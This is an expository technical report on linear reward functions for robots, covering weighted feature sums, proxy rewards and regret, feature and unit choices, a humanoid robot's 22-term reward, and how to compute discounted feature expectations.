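# Linear reward functions for robots: weighted sums of features, and why the same weights produce different behaviour in different environments

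## The model: a robot that maximises a weighted sum of features

A linear reward function expresses a robot's objective as a score. The designer chooses measurable properties of the robot's behaviour, called features, such as the time a delivery takes or the number of times the robot drives onto grass, and gives each one a number, called its weight. The score is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Planning or learning software then searches for the behaviour with the highest score. The model is common in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can), control engineering and research on robots that work around people.

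A robot's behaviour depends on its environment as well as its weights. The weights set how much each feature is worth relative to the others, while the environment determines which combinations of features the robot can achieve. Abbeel and Ng (2004) state this formally at the start of *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: determining the optimal behaviour requires both the reward function and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives the example of a robot that learns to carry dishes, with route length and collision risk as features. A good result in the kitchen where it trained gives no direct information about how it would do in a different kitchen.

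### Environment, policy and reward

The usual mathematical description of a robot's decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a starting state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

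The environment is everything in a Markov decision process (MDP) except the reward function: the states, actions, transition probabilities and starting state. Abbeel and Ng write it as MDP\R, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) calls it a world model.

Abbeel and Ng leave the discount factor inside MDP\R, whereas Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, groups it with the reward. Under Narayan's definition, two robot problems belong to the same "domain" if they share rewards, actions and discount factor, though their states, transition probabilities and starting states may differ. Narayan's grouping suits this report better because the discount factor expresses how much the designer minds delay, which a map does not determine.

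A transition is one step, which consists of a state s, the action a that the robot takes in it, and the next state s'. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including states the robot never reaches, so it specifies more than a route. If nothing is random, a policy with fixed actions produces exactly one trajectory from a given start, and we can compare policies by comparing their routes. If the wheels slip, the same policy produces different trajectories on different runs, and we can only compare policies by their averages across runs.

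The linear reward for a transition is

R(s, a, s') = w · φ(s, a, s') = w₁φ₁(s, a, s') + w₂φ₂(s, a, s') + … + wₖφₖ(s, a, s')

where φ is the list of k features, each a number that one can compute from the transition, and w is the list of weights. An optimal policy is one that maximises the expected discounted sum

E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ].

E is the average over the randomness in the environment and the policy. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.9, each further step of delay multiplies a reward's contribution to the total by 0.9, and at γ = 1, delay doesn't change the contribution.

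A reward can depend on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on the whole transition (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The transition form, which Narayan uses, covers the other two. It also suits a feature like "entered a grass cell", because the robot may try to move forward and slip, and only s' records where it ended up. Abbeel and Ng use features of states and note in a footnote that adding actions creates no further difficulty.

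"Linear" means that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The features themselves can be anything computable, such as the square of a speed or the output of a neural network.

### A delivery robot with two routes

A delivery robot has to reach a door. It can cross a lawn in 4 steps, entering grass cells on the 2nd and 3rd, or follow a path that takes 8 steps and touches no grass. Each run of the task, called an episode, ends when the robot arrives. The designer uses three features: steps taken (weight −1), grass cells entered (−3) and arrival (+20). Nothing in this environment is random, and the discount factor γ is 1, so a route's score is the undiscounted sum of its weighted features.

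| Route | Steps (weight −1) | Grass cells (weight −3) | Arrival (weight +20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 4 | 2 | 1 | −4 − 6 + 20 = 10 |
| Path | 8 | 0 | 1 | −8 + 0 + 20 = 12 |

The transitions on the short route have rewards of −1, −4, −4 and +19, for a total of 10. The path has seven transitions with a reward of −1 and then one of +19, for a total of 12, so the robot takes the path. The path loses 4 points for its four extra steps but avoids losing 6 on two grass cells. The arrival reward doesn't affect this comparison because both routes end at the door. Its weight matters only when comparing them with behaviour that never reaches the door.

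The ratios between the weights determine how the robot trades one feature off against another. Here, one grass cell is as bad as three steps. If the designer doubles all three weights, the scores become 20 and 24 and the robot still takes the path. Shi and Knox (2026) explain in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that only the direction of the weight vector matters, so a designer choosing n weights makes n − 1 free choices, which is two for the delivery robot.

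The lawn is two cells wide and the path is eight steps long. These numbers are part of the map rather than the weights, and the robot's choice depends on them as much as on the weights.

In Narayan's study, participants watched such a robot in some environments and then predicted its route in others they had not seen. The robot was a taxi that picked up a package in a four-by-three grid and delivered it. It lost one point for every action, was penalised for mud, and was rewarded for recharge stations and for the delivery. Narayan drew the mud as plain yellow squares so that nobody could guess from its appearance that it was bad. The participants who predicted best inferred the rewards from the robot's behaviour, then used them to work out its route on the new map. This is only one user study on small grids, but the result is what one would expect from the model, because the rewards stayed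 the same when the map changed.

### True reward, proxy reward and regret

The discussion so far assumes the right weights, but a designer can get them wrong. The true reward captures what the designer wants, while the proxy reward is the function the designer actually gives the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards quick progress and gives grass a lower reward than dirt. When the robot encounters lava, it drives straight in, because her proxy reward omits the heavy lava penalty that her true reward would include. Testing in the lava-free environments she had in mind could not have exposed the omission, since the robot behaves the same there with or without that penalty.

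The regret from such a mistake is the true reward of the best available behaviour minus the true reward of the behaviour the robot adopts. Wilde and Alonso-Mora define it this way for trajectories and call it absolute regret. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use the corresponding difference between policies in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and call it suboptimality.

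Suppose the delivery robot's designer forgets to set the grass weight, leaving it at zero. Under that proxy the short route scores 16 and the path 12, so the robot crosses the lawn. Under the true weights the short route scores 10 and the path 12, so the regret is 2. Now suppose the designer writes −2.5 for grass instead of −3. The short route scores 11 under this proxy and the path still scores 12, so the robot takes the path and the regret is zero, even though the weight is wrong. Regret is therefore always measured for a policy in a particular environment. Villin and colleagues want a reward that works in many environments, so they judge it by its worst suboptimality over a whole set of them.

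### Where the model comes from

Control engineers were adding up weighted terms long before roboticists spoke of reward. They minimise a cost, which is the same as maximising its negative. In the classic case, the cost at each moment is x'Qx + u'Ru, where x is the system's deviation from its target, u is the control effort, and the entries of the matrices Q and R are the weights. The textbook *Control System Design* explains that engineers use this form because the real objective is often hard to express mathematically, and even when it can be expressed, the optimal controller is usually almost impossible to find. A quadratic cost makes the problem somewhat artificial but solvable, and the book says the designer "should not feel guilty" about this compromise.

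Control researchers also asked the reverse question of which weights would make an observed system optimal. In an early report for NASA, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler developed a method for computing such weights for systems controlled by a human operator, but described their data as inconclusive.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour into machine learning. For a small, finite set of states, they treated the reward as a table with one entry per state, but for a possibly infinite set, where a table is impractical, they approximated it with a linear function. They also found that many reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal, which has remained a difficulty in the field.

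Abbeel and Ng gave the linear reward the role it now has in robotics. Their example is highway driving. A driver trades off a safe following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Specifying a reward would require a weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they did not believe they could write down the weights for driving well. They reported, from experience with their own robots and from talks with engineers in industry, that people tend to tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. They proposed instead to assume that an expert driver maximises an unknown weighted sum of known features, and to learn from demonstrations.

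They also noted that the field rests on the presupposition that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi support this by arguing that a slight change in the environment, such as in how noisy the robot's movements are, can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies and at most needs extending to new states. On this argument, the standard for judging behaviour carries over to the new environment, though the behaviour itself may have to change.

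### Why robotics kept it

One reason to use a weighted sum of features is that it takes fewer numbers than a separate reward for every state. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, the world is a grid of 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 states. They divide it into 64 square regions with one feature each, so 64 weights replace 16,384 separate rewards. The delivery robot has three features, and Arora and Doshi cite a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot's preferences over 24.

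The trade-offs are also easy to read when there are few of them. Anyone can check whether entering a grass cell should be penalised as much as taking three steps. But Narayan reports earlier findings that people shown a robot's numerical rewards directly found them overwhelming and unintuitive when the policy and the environment were complex, which is why that line of research teaches with demonstrations.

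Linear rewards probably appeal to researchers mainly because the weights are easy to infer. If a person prefers one trajectory to another, the preference amounts to a single linear inequality on the weights, and standard optimisation methods handle many such inequalities well. Shi and Knox's reasons for assuming a linear reward include interpretability and Ng and Russell's argument that the form is computationally necessary and generally sufficient, but they call the geometry critical because their method of fitting weights only makes sense in the linear setting. That is a good reason for a researcher to adopt the assumption, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences are linear.

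The usual defence of the linear form is that the features can capture whatever the weighted sum cannot. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), a paper on learning users' preferences about robot behaviour, calls the form reasonable because the features can be arbitrarily complex. This is true, but it makes choosing the features the hard part. If a designer cares whether the robot touched the grass at all, and not how often, no weight on a count of grass cells can express that, so someone has to build another feature. Abbeel and Ng give a more limited guarantee for features that don't fully capture the reward. If the true reward equals a weighted sum plus some error in each state, their method does worse than the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest such error. Small errors in every state therefore do little harm, but a single state with a huge unmodelled penalty, such as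 lava, makes the bound useless.

Papers from 2026 still assume this model, often stating it in a single sentence. Villin and colleagues call linear rewards standard in both reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) scores each state by a weighted sum of features and adds up the scores along the trajectory. A designer may write the features by hand, a program may learn them, or a language model may extract them from a description of the task. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses the same formula and treats the weights as "a weighted tradeoff across the task features". *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) defines the features over states and actions and discounts them.

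*Robust Rigid Body Assembly via Contact-Implicit Optimal Control with Exact Second-Order Derivatives* (2026) uses the control engineers' version to plan how a robot fits parts together. It minimises a weighted sum of costs for squared velocities during the motion and for the remaining error in position and rotation at the end. The weights on the final error are much larger, for the same reason that the delivery robot gets 20 points for reaching the door and loses only one for each step.

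## Choosing the features and writing down the reward

To write the delivery robot's reward, the designer had to decide what to measure, in which units, and how much each unit was worth. These decisions are harder for a walking robot, which may have twenty or more features instead of three on a grid. A small change in how the designer defines one of them can completely change the best behaviour.

### States, actions and transitions

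The height of a robot's torso is a feature of a state, because you can compute it from one snapshot of the robot. The size of a motor command is a feature of an action, like the control effort in the control engineers' cost function. A foot striking the ground is a feature of a transition, because the foot has to be in the air before the time step and on the ground after it.

Some features that seem to depend only on the action also depend on the state. *Booster Gym* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a humanoid robot, the Booster T1, to walk, and penalises the torque in its joints. The robot's action sets a target position for each joint, and a motor controller applies a torque that grows with the distance between the joint and its target. The same action therefore produces a large torque in one posture and a small one in another. *Booster Gym* also penalises any change in the action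 from one step to the next. This penalty depends on the previous action, so it fits the form R(s, a, s') only if the state includes that action.

The choice between a state and a transition matters for the delivery robot's arrival feature. So far the episode has ended at the door, so the robot could collect the 20 points only once. Suppose the episode continues, and arrival means "entered the door cell", which is a transition. The robot can step out of the doorway for −1 and back in for −1 + 20, earning 18 points every two steps indefinitely. If arrival instead means "is at the door", which is a state, the robot does best to stay there and collect 19 points on every step. It then receives the 20 points for each step at the door instead of once per delivery, even though its behaviour may look as intended. The designer can avoid both problems by ending the episode at the door, or by rewarding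 only the first entry and adding a record of past entries to the state.

### Indicators, distances and units

An indicator is a feature that is 1 when something happens and 0 otherwise, such as "entered a grass cell". Indicators are easy to interpret but don't capture near misses. A robot that passes a centimetre from a flowerbed scores the same as one that passes a metre away.

A raw distance has no natural limit, so a robot rewarded for its distance from a laptop has a reason to retreat to the far end of the room. Designers therefore transform the measurement so that the feature changes little or not at all outside a chosen range. In *Inducing structure in reward learning by learning features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) use max(0.3 − d, 0) for a robot arm carrying a cup, where d is the horizontal distance to the laptop in metres. The feature is 0.3 directly above the laptop, 0.2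 at ten centimetres, and zero from thirty centimetres outwards. In *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023) pass the height of an arm above a table through an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, so that a demonstration at 75 cm does not affect the weights very differently from one at 70 cm.

Units also affect the weights. If the designer measures a distance in centimetres instead of metres, the feature becomes 100 times larger, so its weight must be 100 times smaller to keep the reward the same. The reward for a four-legged robot in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) has a weight of 10 on keeping the gait in rhythm and −0.00002 on the squared force on the feet. If the force is in newtons, 200 newtons on one foot gives a squared force of 40,000, so even the much smaller weight produces a penalty of 0.8.

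Wang and colleagues penalise torque twice, once as the squared torque (weight −0.0002) and once as the squared fraction of the motor's maximum (weight −0.01). For a motor at full torque, with an illustrative maximum of 100 newton-metres, the first penalty is 2 and the second is 0.01, although the second weight is fifty times as large. Weights therefore measure importance only if the features have comparable ranges. Bobu and colleagues normalise their features for this reason.

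A feature that accumulates along a trajectory grows with the number of samples, so Avaei and colleagues resample every trajectory to the same number of states before they compare totals. *TeleGate* (2026), a system for controlling humanoids remotely, multiplies the weighted terms by the length of a time step, 0.02 seconds, which turns the weights into rates per second. This works well for lasting conditions such as a tilted torso, but halving the time step halves the penalty for an event that occupies a single step, such as a collision.

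The cell size of the delivery robot's grid is a similar choice that is easy to miss. If the designer redraws the map with cells half as wide and keeps the same weights, the short route takes 8 steps and enters 4 grass cells, and the path takes 16 steps. The robot still arrives only once, so arrival is worth half as much relative to walking.

### Weights as exchange rates

Once the units are fixed, a designer can check the ratio between two weights, such as three steps per grass cell, by asking whether she would send the robot three steps out of its way to avoid one cell of grass. Arrival is worth 20 steps, so if the robot could give up at the start for a score of 0, it would not attempt any delivery that needed more than 20 steps, even if the route crossed no grass.

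Setting such rates is harder when the features have no common measure. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example from earlier work, that it is difficult to put a sensible dollar value on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The rates are also constant under a linear reward. The tenth grass cell carries the same penalty as the first, equal to that of three steps. A designer who thinks each further crossing damages a worn lawn more needs to add another feature.

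### Which rewrites are harmless

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, as doubling did for the delivery robot. However, a learning program that adds a fixed bonus for random exploration may behave differently after doubling, because the bonus is smaller relative to the reward. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking of the policies. Changing a feature's unit doesn't affect the best policy if the designer adjusts its weight to match. Potential-based shaping, which adds hints that cancel out along a trajectory, doesn't affect it either.

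Adding the same constant to the reward at every step leaves behaviour unchanged if all trajectories have the same number of steps, since each then gains the same amount. Bobu and colleagues remark that any affine transformation of a reward, meaning a rescaling plus a constant, induces the same behaviour. With a positive scale, that is true under the same condition, but it fails for the delivery robot, whose episodes end on arrival and so can vary in length.

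Suppose the designer dislikes negative numbers and adds 2 to the reward of every step. The discount factor is now 0.99, so that an endless trajectory has a finite score. "Wandering" means walking forever without touching grass or reaching the door.

| Behaviour | Original score | Score with 2 added per step |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 9.6 | 17.4 |
| Path | 10.9 | 26.4 |
| Wandering forever | −100 | 100 |

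Each ordinary step now earns −1 + 2 = 1 point, and an endless series of these steps is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The path earns about 7.7 for its eight steps and 18.6 for the discounted arrival, a total of 26.4, so the robot gets the most reward by never delivering anything. Any offset above about 1.2 has this effect.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can also change the route. With no discounting, subtracting 1 at every step lowers the total reward of the short route from 10 to 6 and that of the path from 12 to 4, so the robot crosses the lawn instead. The feature "steps taken" increases by 1 on every transition, so adding a constant at every step is the same as changing that feature's weight.

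Walking robots can have the opposite problem to the wandering delivery robot. Their episodes usually end when they fall, so if an ordinary step has a negative reward, falling over at once can be the best policy. To prevent this, designers often add a small reward for every step the robot stays up. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives this term a weight of 1.0, the same as most of its terms for imitating a reference motion.

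### What "linear" restricts

Because a feature can be any computable number, the reward is linear in the weights but not necessarily in the robot's position or speed.

*Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2021) gives exp(−(φ − a)²) as an example of a reward that a weighted sum approximates badly. This reward is a bell curve that peaks where the feature φ equals a. If φ is the robot's speed, no weight on φ can produce that curve, because a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with speed. Wang and colleagues use almost exactly this formula to reward the humanoid for matching a commanded speed, but they make the whole bell curve the feature and put a weight on that.

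If a feature is a bell curve over speed, the curve's centre and width are not weights, so a method that only adjusts weights cannot tune them. A designer can make the preferred speed depend on the weights by using both the speed v and its square v² as features. With weights 2a and −1, the sum 2av − v² is highest at v = a, so the ratio of the weights sets the preferred speed. Avaei and colleagues instead use nine bell curves spread over the range of speeds, each with its own weight, which can represent preferences with more than one peak.

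A weighted sum can represent any reward that depends on the state and the action if the robot has one indicator feature for each state-action pair. Each weight is then the reward for its own pair. But on a grid of 30 cells with four actions, the designer now has 120 weights, and none of them applies to grass in general. When the robot moves to another garden, the weight for "go north from cell 17" is useless, while a weight for "entered a grass cell" still applies. The restriction on linear rewards therefore comes from using a few features that keep their meaning on a new map.

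A weighted sum of separate features also cannot represent interactions between them. Suppose that driving on grass does little harm in dry weather and a lot in wet weather. With one weight for grass and another for rain, entering a grass cell lowers the reward by the same amount in both. The designer has to add a product, "entered a grass cell while it was wet", with its own weight. Rewards for walking robots contain many such products. A foot should move quickly while it swings and stay still while it supports the robot, so Wang and colleagues multiply the foot's squared speed by an indicator that it is on the ground. The designer has no obvious way to know in advance which products matter, and 22 features already allow 231 pairs.

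### Tasks that depend on history

Some preferences depend on what happened earlier. A designer who cares only whether the robot touched the grass at all can use the feature "entered grass for the first time", but the state must then record whether the robot has already been on the grass. With a weight of −3 on that feature, the short route scores −4 − 3 + 20 = 13, more than the path's 12.

Without such a note, there may be no choice of features and weights that works. Suppose the delivery robot has to go to the door and come back, and the designer wants it to cross the lawn on exactly one of the two journeys, either one. Let A and B be the scores for going out over the lawn and by the path, and C and D the scores for coming back over the lawn and by the path, with no discounting. Both acceptable plans, A + D and B + C, would have to score higher than both unacceptable ones, A + C and B +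 D. But the two acceptable scores add up to A + B + C + D, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable plans cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

Abel and colleagues prove results of this kind for all Markov rewards, which depend only on the current transition. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions is acceptable. If the state records only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes these four policies better than all the rest. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal ones under some reward if and only if it consists of every policy that keeps to a list of permitted actions for each state. A reward that makes "always north" and "always east" optimal must therefore do the same for a policy that goes north in one cell and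 east in the next. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes a random mixture the only optimal policy, so a designer who wants a patrol robot to be unpredictable cannot get this from the reward alone.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting some of the sets had no reward that expressed them. Random sets are not tasks that anyone wants, so this result does not show how often a designer will run into the problem. A designer can often accept one of the good policies instead of requiring all of them to be equally good. She can also add the missing history to the state, although each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Some trade-offs are also never optimal under any weights, but this is a separate limit that concerns the choice among achievable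 behaviours rather than memory.

They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward expressing it in all of them. If a common reward exists for a known, finite list of environments, their algorithm can find one using linear programming, a standard method for satisfying many linear inequalities at once. The theorem is a problem for a designer who wants a robot to behave in a particular way in each environment. If she instead cares about a fixed trade-off between measurable features, the same weights express it everywhere, even when the resulting behaviour differs.

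### Features the designer left out

This assumes that the designer knows which features matter. Bobu and colleagues think it is impossible to list them all in advance for most real tasks. Leaving out a feature has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, which is why Alice's robot drove into lava.

A robot can sometimes detect that its reward function is missing a feature. In one of Bobu and colleagues' methods, a person pushes the arm away from its planned course, and the robot computes the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, the correction was probably meant to change something those features don't measure, and the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

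To teach the robot a feature, the person guides the arm from a place where the feature is high to one where it is low, for example from directly above the laptop outwards. The feature's value only has to decrease steadily along the recorded movement, which is called a feature trace. For most features the person doesn't have to supply any numbers, but if a trace starts or ends partway through the feature's range, they must give a percentage to show where. Each state in the trace should have a higher value than every later state, so a trace of 31 states gives 465 ordered pairs, and a small neural network learns a feature that respects this ordering. The reward is still a weighted sum, with the network's output as one of the terms.

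The method needed fairly little data for simple features, and four traces were enough for height above the table or distance from the laptop. For a feature that penalised passing over or between two objects, the researchers collected up to 40 traces, and the network learned only the feature's general shape from ten. Rewards built on expert-taught features were closer to the true reward than rewards a neural network learned directly from demonstrations. In a task with one simple feature, however, the neural network caught up given enough data.

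The results with novices were mixed. Twelve people, all with a technical background, gave ten traces per feature in a simulator. Adding one of their features to a set of known ones still produced a better reward than the comparison method, but building the whole reward from several of their features gave no reliable advantage. The comparison favoured the other method, which had expert demonstrations from a real arm, but the result suggests that errors in learned features can add up. Even the experts had difficulty training on positions and orientations together because of irrelevant correlations, so they used one or the other.

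Learned features have since taken other forms. A language model can propose them from a description of the task, as in the work on language-guided representation editing mentioned earlier. *T-GMP* (2026) trains humanoids to walk over varied terrain and adds a learned "style" term, which scores how closely the robot's transitions resemble expert motion. According to *T-GMP*, this makes the policy much less sensitive to the other weights. That would reduce tuning, but the designer has to supply motion data, and a unit of "style" is harder to compare with steps or grass cells.

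### A humanoid's reward, term by term

The reward that Wang and colleagues use for the Booster T1 robot illustrates most of these choices. It is a weighted sum of 22 terms, computed 50 times a second. They divide the terms into tracking, gait and regularisation; the more specific purposes below follow from the formulas.

| Term | What it measures | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1 on every step | 0.025 | Keep the episode going |
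| Forward velocity | Bell curve around the command | 1.0 | Obey the joystick |
| Sideways velocity | Bell curve around the command | 1.0 | Obey the joystick |
| Turning velocity | Bell curve around the command | 0.5 | Obey the joystick |
| Base height | Squared error in torso height | −20 | Prevent crouching |
| Orientation | Squared tilt, from the direction of gravity | −5 | Keep the torso upright |
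| Torque | Squared torque | −0.0002 | Limit effort |
| Torque tiredness | Squared fraction of maximum torque | −0.01 | Spare motors near their limit |
| Power | Positive mechanical power | −0.0002 | Save energy |
| Vertical velocity | Squared vertical speed | −2 | Prevent bouncing |
| Roll and pitch velocity | Squared rate of tilting | −0.2 | Prevent wobbling |
| Joint velocity | Squared joint speed | −0.0001 | Discourage fast joint movements |
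| Joint acceleration | Squared joint acceleration | −0.0000001 | Discourage jerky joint movements |
| Base acceleration | Squared torso acceleration | −0.0001 | Smooth the torso's motion |
| Action rate | Squared change in command | −1 | Prevent jittery commands |
| Joint position limit | Number of joints past a limit | −1 | Protect the joints |
| Collision | Number of collisions | −1 | Keep body parts from hitting things |
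| Feet swing | 1 if a foot is up when it should be | 3 | Step in rhythm |
| Feet slip | Squared speed of a foot on the ground | −0.1 | Prevent sliding |
| Feet yaw | Squared angle between feet and torso | −1 | Point the feet forwards |
| Feet roll | Squared sideways tilt of the feet | −0.1 | Keep the soles level |
| Feet distance | Shortfall from a minimum gap | −1 | Keep the feet apart |

The weight on height, −20, is the largest, again partly because of the units. A torso ten centimetres too low reduces the reward by 20 × 0.1² = 0.2 per step, a fifth of the reward for matching the commanded forward speed.

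Wang and colleagues also replace the table's weighted sum with zero for any step where it is negative, so that the robot cannot gain by ending the episode early. This makes the reward non-linear, and it gives all steps with negative sums the same reward, however bad they are. Applied to the delivery robot, the same rule would turn the −1 for a step and the −4 for a step onto grass into zeros. Both routes would score 19 without discounting, and the robot would have no reason to keep off the lawn. The rule affects the humanoid less, because that robot can earn up to 2.5 points a step for tracking alone and probably stays above zero once it walks well.

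The trained robot walked in every direction on grass, soil, asphalt and tiles, and recovered when a 10-kilogram ball struck it. These tests used only the finished policy, so we can't tell from them how much each term contributed. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained the same model of robot, among others, with fewer than ten terms, adding one only when they found they needed it. This gives some reason to doubt that all 22 terms are necessary, but their training algorithms were also different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

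Some of the extra terms may help a robot learn to walk without changing what counts as good walking. Abel and colleagues distinguish between using a reward to define the task and using it to guide the learner. Seo and colleagues give the penalties small weights at first and raise them as the robot stays up for longer. The small weights make it easier for the robot to discover how to walk at all, before the larger ones penalise bad walking in full.

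## Computing the discounted feature totals of a trajectory or a policy

Under a linear reward, the score of a behaviour depends only on how much of each feature the behaviour produces, and when, so we can add up each feature first and apply the weights afterwards.

### Feature totals and feature expectations

The feature totals of a trajectory ξ are the discounted sums of its features:

Φ(ξ) = Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

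The discounted feature totals are a list of k numbers, one for each feature. At γ = 1 they are plain counts. With the delivery robot's features in the order steps, grass cells, arrival, the short route has totals (4, 2, 1) and the path has (8, 0, 1).

The feature expectation of a policy is the average of these totals over its runs:

μ(π) = E[Φ(ξ)]

Suppose rain has made the lawn slippery, and each attempt to leave a grass cell fails with probability 0.2, keeping the robot in place for that step. The robot has to leave two grass cells, so 64% of its crossings still take four steps and the rest take longer. The feature expectation averages the discounted feature totals over all crossings.

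Feature expectations also describe behaviour in a readable way. Abbeel and Ng recorded two minutes of polite driving in a simulator and got 0.598 for the right lane, 0.203 for the middle lane, 0.133 for the left lane, 0.066 for driving off the road on the right, and 0 for collisions. The lane and off-road figures add up to 1, so one can read them as shares of driving time. When the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, the collision figure rose to 0.117.

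### Why one calculation serves every set of weights

The discounted reward of a trajectory is

Σₜ γᵗ (w · φₜ) = w · Σₜ γᵗ φₜ = w · Φ(ξ)

where φₜ is short for the features of step t. The weights can move outside the sum because they are the same at every step. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the expected discounted reward of a policy, called its value, is

V(π) = E[w · Φ(ξ)] = w · μ(π)

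The environment and the policy affect the value only through μ(π), which does not depend on the weights w. Once μ(π) is known, finding the policy's value under any weights takes k multiplications.

For a single known trajectory, the easiest way to compute the totals is to start at the end. The totals from any step onwards are that step's features plus γ times the totals from the next step onwards. Here is the short route on a dry lawn at γ = 0.9:

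| Step | Features of this step | Totals from this step to the door |
|---|---|---|
| 4th | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 3rd | (1, 1, 0) | (1.9, 1, 0.9) |
| 2nd | (1, 1, 0) | (2.71, 1.9, 0.81) |
| 1st | (1, 0, 0) | (3.439, 1.71, 0.729) |

With the original weights of −1, −3 and 20, the route is worth −3.439 − 5.13 + 14.58 = 6.011. If the designer doubles the grass penalty to −6, the route is worth −3.439 − 10.26 + 14.58 = 0.881, which takes one new multiplication and no new planning to compute. The path's totals are (5.695, 0, 0.478), so it is worth 3.871 under the original weights. This is less than the short route, although the path was better without discounting.

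The identity gives the value of a policy the designer already has, but does not find a better one. The three totals also depend on the discount factor, so changing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 means recomputing them from the trajectory. If the reward isn't linear, as when a designer replaces negative rewards with zero, the totals no longer determine the value. Because μ is an average, it also hides differences between runs. Without discounting, a policy that enters one grass cell on every run has the same grass expectation as one that enters ten on every tenth run and none on the others.

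Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every set of weights. Abbeel and Ng show that for weight vectors of length at most 1, the values of two policies differ by no more than the distance between their feature expectations. A robot can therefore imitate an expert by matching the expert's feature expectations.

### Solving a recursion

Working backwards also works when the outcome of an action is random. Let ψ(s, a) be the expected feature totals if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the policy π afterwards. Then

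ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s, a, s') + γ ψ(s', π(s')) ]

where the average is over the next state s'. The feature expectation of the whole policy is the value of ψ at the starting state and the policy's first action. This has the form of the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for the value of a policy, with features in the place of rewards. As Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, point out, any method that can learn the value of a policy can therefore learn ψ as well.

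On the wet lawn, consider the robot on the second grass cell, trying to move to the door. It uses one step whatever happens. With probability 0.8 it arrives, and with probability 0.2 it faces the same situation one step later. Its expected totals x from there on satisfy

x = (1, 0, 0.8) + 0.9 × 0.2 × x

so x = (1, 0, 0.8) / 0.82, or about (1.220, 0, 0.976). Repeating this for the earlier cells gives (3.755, 1.690, 0.694) for the whole route. Under the original weights it is worth 5.05, compared with 6.01 on the dry lawn.

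In a larger environment, the robot may return to earlier states, and there is no last step to start from. The recursion is then a system of linear equations, with one equation per state for each feature. A program can solve the system directly or apply the update repeatedly until the values stop changing. Either method gives exact answers without simulated runs, so it suits an environment with known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states.

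### Averaging sampled trajectories

Often a program can simulate an environment but has no access to its transition probabilities. It must then estimate feature expectations by running the policy, as Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) note in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*. The program computes the feature totals of each run and averages them. The same procedure works for a physical robot or a human driver, since it requires only recorded trajectories.

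To compute feature totals for a run that never ends, Abbeel and Ng cut it off after H = log(ε(1 − γ)) / log γ steps. If the features lie between 0 and 1, the remaining steps add at most ε to any total. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, H rounds up to 44 steps.

They also prove how many runs are enough. For k features between 0 and 1, it suffices to average

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories, where log is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated list is then within a distance of ε/2 of the true one, leaving aside any error from stopping runs early. The number of runs increases slightly faster than the number of features. Halving ε quadruples it, while a smaller δ adds little. The discount factor matters a great deal because a total can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The number of states and the complexity of the policy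 do not appear in the formula, so sampling remains practical in environments too large for solving the recursion exactly.

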